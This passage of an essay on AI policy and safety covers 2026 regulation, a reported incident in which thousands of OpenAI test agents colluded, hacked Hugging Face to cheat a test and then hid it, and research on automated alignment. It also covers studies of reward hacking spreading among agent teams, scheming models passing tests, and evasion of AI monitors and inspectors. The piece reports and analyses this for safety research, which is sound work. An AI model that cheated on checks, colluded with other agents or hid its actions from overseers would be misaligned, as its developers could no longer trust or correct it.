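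The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 is weaker than any of these laws because it is voluntary. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to set up internal controls and oversight teams, hire outside auditors, and let an independent committee review the auditors' findings. The accord could make compulsory audits easier to introduce by creating a profession of AI auditors, but it could also give Congress an excuse not to require them. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that same month, though they might have done so without the accord.

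### The OpenAI incident as a warning

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was close to the kind of early warning the advocate had in mind. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 10,000 agents. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that, according to METR's president, roughly 1,200 of them began exchanging messages and about 700 helped break into Hugging Face. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and then spent days trying to hide it.

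California's reporting rule did not bring this incident to light. A state official said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that, apart from harm from a catastrophic risk, the law's definition mostly covers incidents that cause death or injury. Nobody was hurt in this one. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators it had invited, who agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. Reporting that starts only after an injury is of little use against a danger whose first serious harm might be too great to recover from.

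Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He has an interest in saying so, but under the bill's compulsory audits, investigators would at least not have needed OpenAI's permission.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, members of both parties in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require leading developers to build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it (Stan, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, 2026). California had given up a similar requirement two years earlier. In August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, and OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Because SB 53 already existed, OpenAI had something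 specific to ask for, which is some support for starting with modest rules.

The rules that followed are weaker than the proposals. In September Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary framework for independent assessment of AI systems. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office credits the idea to an expert panel that the governor had appointed before the attack. In October the federal government issued ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. By the start of December Congress had passed no binding safety law in response.

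The companies changed faster than the law did. Amodei called for pacing partly because of the incident, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in late September after further incidents involving government websites.

The attack's influence is also hard to separate from that of other events in those months. Three senators were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill in September, and people familiar with the talks said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

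The warning didn't settle the main political objection either, because an accident at an American company can show that AI is dangerous without showing that a rival would stop. At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research said of the recent incidents, "These are our warning shots." Senator Joni Ernst responded to talk of slowing down by saying that China would not pause if the United States did.

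### A weak federal law as a ceiling

A weak law can directly block stronger ones, which is a more concrete worry than regulation fatigue. In the United States, Congress can override state rules, and several federal drafts would do so. A House draft from June 2026 would have required developers to disclose catastrophic risks while barring states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

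Anthropic circulated its own draft in October. Lau and colleagues' *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* explains that the draft would make outside evaluations compulsory, which SB 53 does not, but would override SB 53. The government could ask a court to block a model only if people could foresee that the model might soon kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or do $1 billion of damage, through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Critics said this restriction could make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. An Anthropic official replied that the company would reconsider the thresholds and the part that overrides state laws.

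A federal law that set a minimum and let states go further would avoid this problem. But companies dislike following fifty sets of rules, so they may support a stronger national law in exchange for a single standard that states could not exceed. The exchange could be worthwhile, but only if Congress can raise the standard later, because the states no longer could.

The November elections made a stronger law more likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau et al., *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But President Trump prefers light regulation, and Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill has to survive his veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. With 259 seats in the House and 56 in the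 Senate, Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to join them.

Five months is too short to conclude that the attack on Hugging Face failed as a warning. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole, which was fast for a treaty. The same interval after the attack would end in November 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to automate all AI research in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development, so even rules that strengthened as quickly as the ozone treaties might come too late.

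## What AI systems short of superintelligence can contribute

If governments strengthen laws too slowly, AI might make up some of the lost time. A company could build one limited AI that carries out the decisive step, such as stopping every other AI project. Or many people could use ordinary AI systems to do more safety research, fix more software and inspect more data centres, which would make each partial measure more effective.

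### An AI built for one task

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that follows human orders that each take a limited amount of effort to finish. If it is told to paint a car pink, it paints that car and stops. The opposite is a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals for the world using its own judgment.

A limited AI might be easier to make safe because it can ask its users what an unclear order means, it needs only enough power for its task, and its developers have to specify only that task rather than everything people value. Arbital suggests that this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

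The developers still have to find a pivotal act that lets them leave out the most dangerous abilities. For example, an AI that understands machines and materials extremely well but is not allowed to model human minds in detail might build the equipment for uploading researchers without learning how to manipulate its operators. But Arbital's *Limited AGI* warns that particular abilities often come from general ones, and that an AI has reasons to seek more power in many kinds of situations.

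A commenter on the proposal doubted that an AI could carry out orders well unless it was also good at predicting its users. Another replied that an AI might learn to avoid side effects, and to report any large ones it expected, much more easily than it could learn all of human values. Neither could cite a working design. Even a perfect AI of this kind would carry out its users' orders, so they would be tempted to abuse it for as long as they had it.

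### Pressure inside the winning project

A pivotal act AI is usually meant to give its makers time. *A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time*, a 2024 LessWrong post, argues that such an AI might not give them much, even if it worked perfectly and removed all outside competition.

In the post's main scenario, a team has been enhancing its own intelligence, trying each new version of the method on a quarter of its members. A limited AI then uploads the team and protects it from every rival. The most recently enhanced group notices that the enhancement has changed its values. The others could discover this at any time and vote to take away the group's say, so the group has a reason to persuade everyone to launch a Sovereign quickly, before anyone has properly examined the goal they would give it.

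Such a goal can have a serious hidden flaw. For years, nobody noticed that one prominent proposal for combining everybody's wishes would give extra influence to people who want to hurt others.

A simpler scenario in the same post involves only ordinary politics. The public controls the limited AI and can launch a Sovereign by a two-thirds vote. A majority that is shrinking every year may launch the Sovereign it prefers while it still has the votes. A government that expected to lose office might want to end an international pause for the same reason. A minimum waiting period that no majority could shorten would help, but whoever controlled an AI able to stop every rival could probably also break that rule.

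One commenter objected that an act must provide ample time to be pivotal, but Arbital's definition doesn't include that requirement. Even a pivotal act would therefore need a plan for what its makers do next.

### Joe Carlsmith's "AI for AI safety"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (March 2025), prefers what he calls "a pivotal act by a thousand cuts", in which many AI systems and many people share the work. He wants them to help developers build more capable AI safely, and to help people judge the risk and hold development back when they need to.

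He describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. In the other, people use trustworthy AI to improve safety, which lets them safely use more capable AI for the next round. The second loop has to outpace the first or restrain it.

In the simple race between danger and a solution, catastrophe comes first 80% of the time. That risk stays the same if AI speeds up both equally. If AI doubles the danger but makes safety research four times as fast, the risk falls to 67%. If AI doubles the danger and makes safety research only 50% faster, the risk rises to 84%.

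Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI systems can radically improve safety but can't take over, given the precautions in place. If governments and companies will slow down only for a limited time, he thinks a slowdown may be most useful inside this range. Better precautions would widen the range. But he isn't sure it exists, or that developers would stay in it for long. He also accepts that early restraint could make later restraint easier, so he doesn't think the sweet spot is a conclusive reason to put off slowing down.

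He takes three objections most seriously. People may be unable to tell whether an AI has done good safety work. A power-seeking AI may sabotage that work. And any AI able to help much may also be able to take over, in which case no level of capability would be both useful and safe. A commenter added that each developer has its own limit on what it can build safely, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. AI that makes one company very careful does little about a careless rival, unless the careful company's work also protects everyone else.

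### Alignment research

Carlsmith considers alignment research the most important use, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports an attempt to automate some of it. The experiment used a weak model to teach a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising a superintelligence. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 in a further five days, for about $18,000.

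Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the copies had worked on. But when Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's real training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one method this way, so neither this failure nor the score of 0.97 is conclusive.

A larger study followed in August. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) set teams of five Claude agents to work on ten problems, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. The agents proposed training methods, tried them on small models and used the scores to improve their next attempts. They were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and a method failed if it made the small model noticeably worse at general tasks.

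The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the problem. These methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for methods from experienced human researchers. This comparison favours the agents, because they could make more than 150 attempts while the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human.

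The most relevant result for Carlsmith's second loop came from a weaker model working on a stronger one. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours working on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, close to the 72% for the version Anthropic released. The result covers only the ten problems in the study, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training.

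### Research that nobody can grade

All these experiments gave the agents a score to improve. A formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude would be an even clearer case, because a computer could check every step and nobody would have to trust Claude. Much of alignment research has no such check.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems doing alignment research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe without intending to deceive them. Developers train AI to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people miss. AI systems also make mistakes that no human would, and they produce so much research that reviewers may have to hurry.

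Studies that are each correct can still mislead when combined. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. An honest model always passes each test, and a scheming one passes half the time. If the model passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten tests rely on the same assumption. If there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, and a scheming model would then pass every test, the chance that the model is scheming falls only to about 9%. AI systems doing research are especially likely to share such an assumption if they have the same weights and training.

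Other sciences have recovered from similar mistakes. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But with a sufficiently powerful AI, researchers might not discover their mistake until it causes a catastrophe.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible approaches. Researchers could break a hard judgment into parts that people can check, though someone would still have to combine the parts. Or they could train AI on easier tasks and hope that its good judgment carries over to harder ones.

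Recent evidence on whether alignment training carries over is mixed. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to influence a model by training it on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The effects did not carry over to more realistic tests, and they tended to disappear once the model was trained to reason, which is the kind of later training that the August study left out.

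*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent papers, reports that training a model on cases resembling a test improved its behaviour on that test but not in separate audits, while teaching it the reasons for good behaviour worked more widely. Alignment training can therefore carry over to new situations, but researchers can't yet rely on this where they can't check. *Returning to ARC* notes that even optimists typically expect oversight to fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour when someone points it out, and that nobody knows when that point will come.

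### Cheating that spreads

Automated researchers usually work in groups, which creates another problem. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents in total, that used programming problems with a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and agents could pass it only by cheating in a way the instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code anyway.

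In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94% of those who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work. When agents got a new problem in the same conversation, the share who cheated again was 70% among those who had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those who hadn't. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

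Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, 34% of the agents who saw a rejected cheat still used one. Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after a second. But most agents ignored a warning once the system had accepted a cheat.

Results also varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so a model's good record in one setting may not hold in another. Vaid also used only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

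Anthropic's August agents shared a forum, a leaderboard and one another's code, so a cheat could easily spread among them. Monitoring found cheating in only 2.4% of about 1,600 records of their work. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and others hid a forbidden step. The low rate suggests that strict checks and a well-behaved model can keep cheating rare when the task has a score. A reviewer would have much more trouble detecting cheating if the agents were writing arguments about whether the next model was safe.

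### Finding and fixing software flaws

Secure software makes it harder for an AI to escape or for a spy to steal one. In 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations to help them secure their systems, and used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

The model finds flaws much faster than people fix them. Anthropic said that as of May 22 it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes, or about 6% (Openwall, 2026). It said that human checking was the slowest step. Anthropic's public count later listed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 94%, and maintainers of the affected software had received about 5,100 reports. Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 fixes, which would be about 4% of those reports.

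Some of the gap exists because many reports are duplicates or mistaken. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing receipts* notes that Anthropic had marked more reports as withdrawn or duplicate than as fixed. It also cites the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who received five reports and found only one real vulnerability. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered its totals in November because many findings were duplicates. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to sort through these reports before they can fix anything.

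Companies with paid security staff are coping better. According to Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual. This is especially encouraging for reducing existential risk, because the computers that most need protecting belong to AI companies and data centres, which can afford such staff. But they also depend on open-source software, so they can't ignore the backlog.

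Carlsmith suggests that AI that is good at proofs might eventually prove large amounts of code secure, rather than just finding flaws one at a time, and that this could radically improve the world's computer security. A proof covers only the properties that someone specified, but it would at least spare people from checking thousands of separate reports. But he notes that better security would also make it harder for countries to deter a reckless rival by breaking into its computers and sabotaging its AI project.

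### Checking compliance with an agreement

Some small-scale evidence suggests that AI inspectors could search companies' code for violations of an agreement. Vaid's reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. In the August study, one monitor read each method's code before it ran, and another checked whether the agent had described the code accurately.

A government hiding a project would be much harder to catch. It could practise against a copy of the AI inspector until it found code that got through, and one success might be enough. The two sides of a treaty would also have to agree on who trains the inspector, since each could suspect the other of giving it a blind spot. Two inspectors from rival countries, each able to call in humans, would be safer than one, provided they did not share weaknesses.

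IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to prepare for this by working with industry on test sites, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre. Engineers could then look for weaknesses before a treaty depended on the technology. AI could also help design the equipment. That may be its most useful contribution here, because people can test a tamper-proof camera or a chip monitor more thoroughly than an AI inspector's judgment.

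### Forecasting and negotiation

Carlsmith also wants AI to forecast the effects of new models and to help rivals reach agreements. Forecasting suits AI training because developers can score thousands of predictions once events unfold. An AI with a good record might warn officials that a model will soon have a dangerous capability. But its record would come from ordinary events, and nobody can score repeated forecasts of an AI takeover.

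In a negotiation, an AI could search for terms that people had overlooked or design ways to make promises easier to verify. For example, the United States and China could each tell a sealed system the least they would accept, and it would reveal only whether a deal was possible, so neither government would have to show weakness first. This would help if they both wanted an agreement and couldn't find one, but not if either preferred to race. Both would also have to trust the system with their secrets, and an AI skilled enough to bring rivals together might also be able to manipulate them.

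### Whether a safe AI is too weak to matter

Yudkowsky claimed that an AI weak enough to be safe is too weak to stop every rival project. The evidence from 2026 doesn't contradict this, because an AI that finds a flaw in a web browser or makes a small model less deceptive doesn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

Claude did useful work on several alignment failures, and a weaker version improved a stronger one. This counts against the broader view that AI can't contribute to alignment until somebody has solved most of the problem. But today's systems are not the harmless ones Yudkowsky had in mind, since OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's computers. The best models are now useful and somewhat dangerous without being able to take over, which is roughly the "sweet spot" Carlsmith hoped for.

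But the same models also speed up research on more capable AI, where results are generally easier to measure. Suppose half of alignment research has answers that a computer can grade, and AI makes that half ten times as fast. Alignment research as a whole then goes only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. That is slightly less than the doubling in METR's central estimate for Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks. Even infinitely fast work on the gradable half would only double the overall speed. Temporarily keeping new models out of capabilities research, while allowing their use in safety research, would improve the balance between the two.

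Yudkowsky's claim also matters less if the AI only has to help willing governments catch violators of a worldwide halt. But nobody has built an AI inspector good enough to make such a halt enforceable, and the experiments with AI reviewers are far from showing that anyone can.
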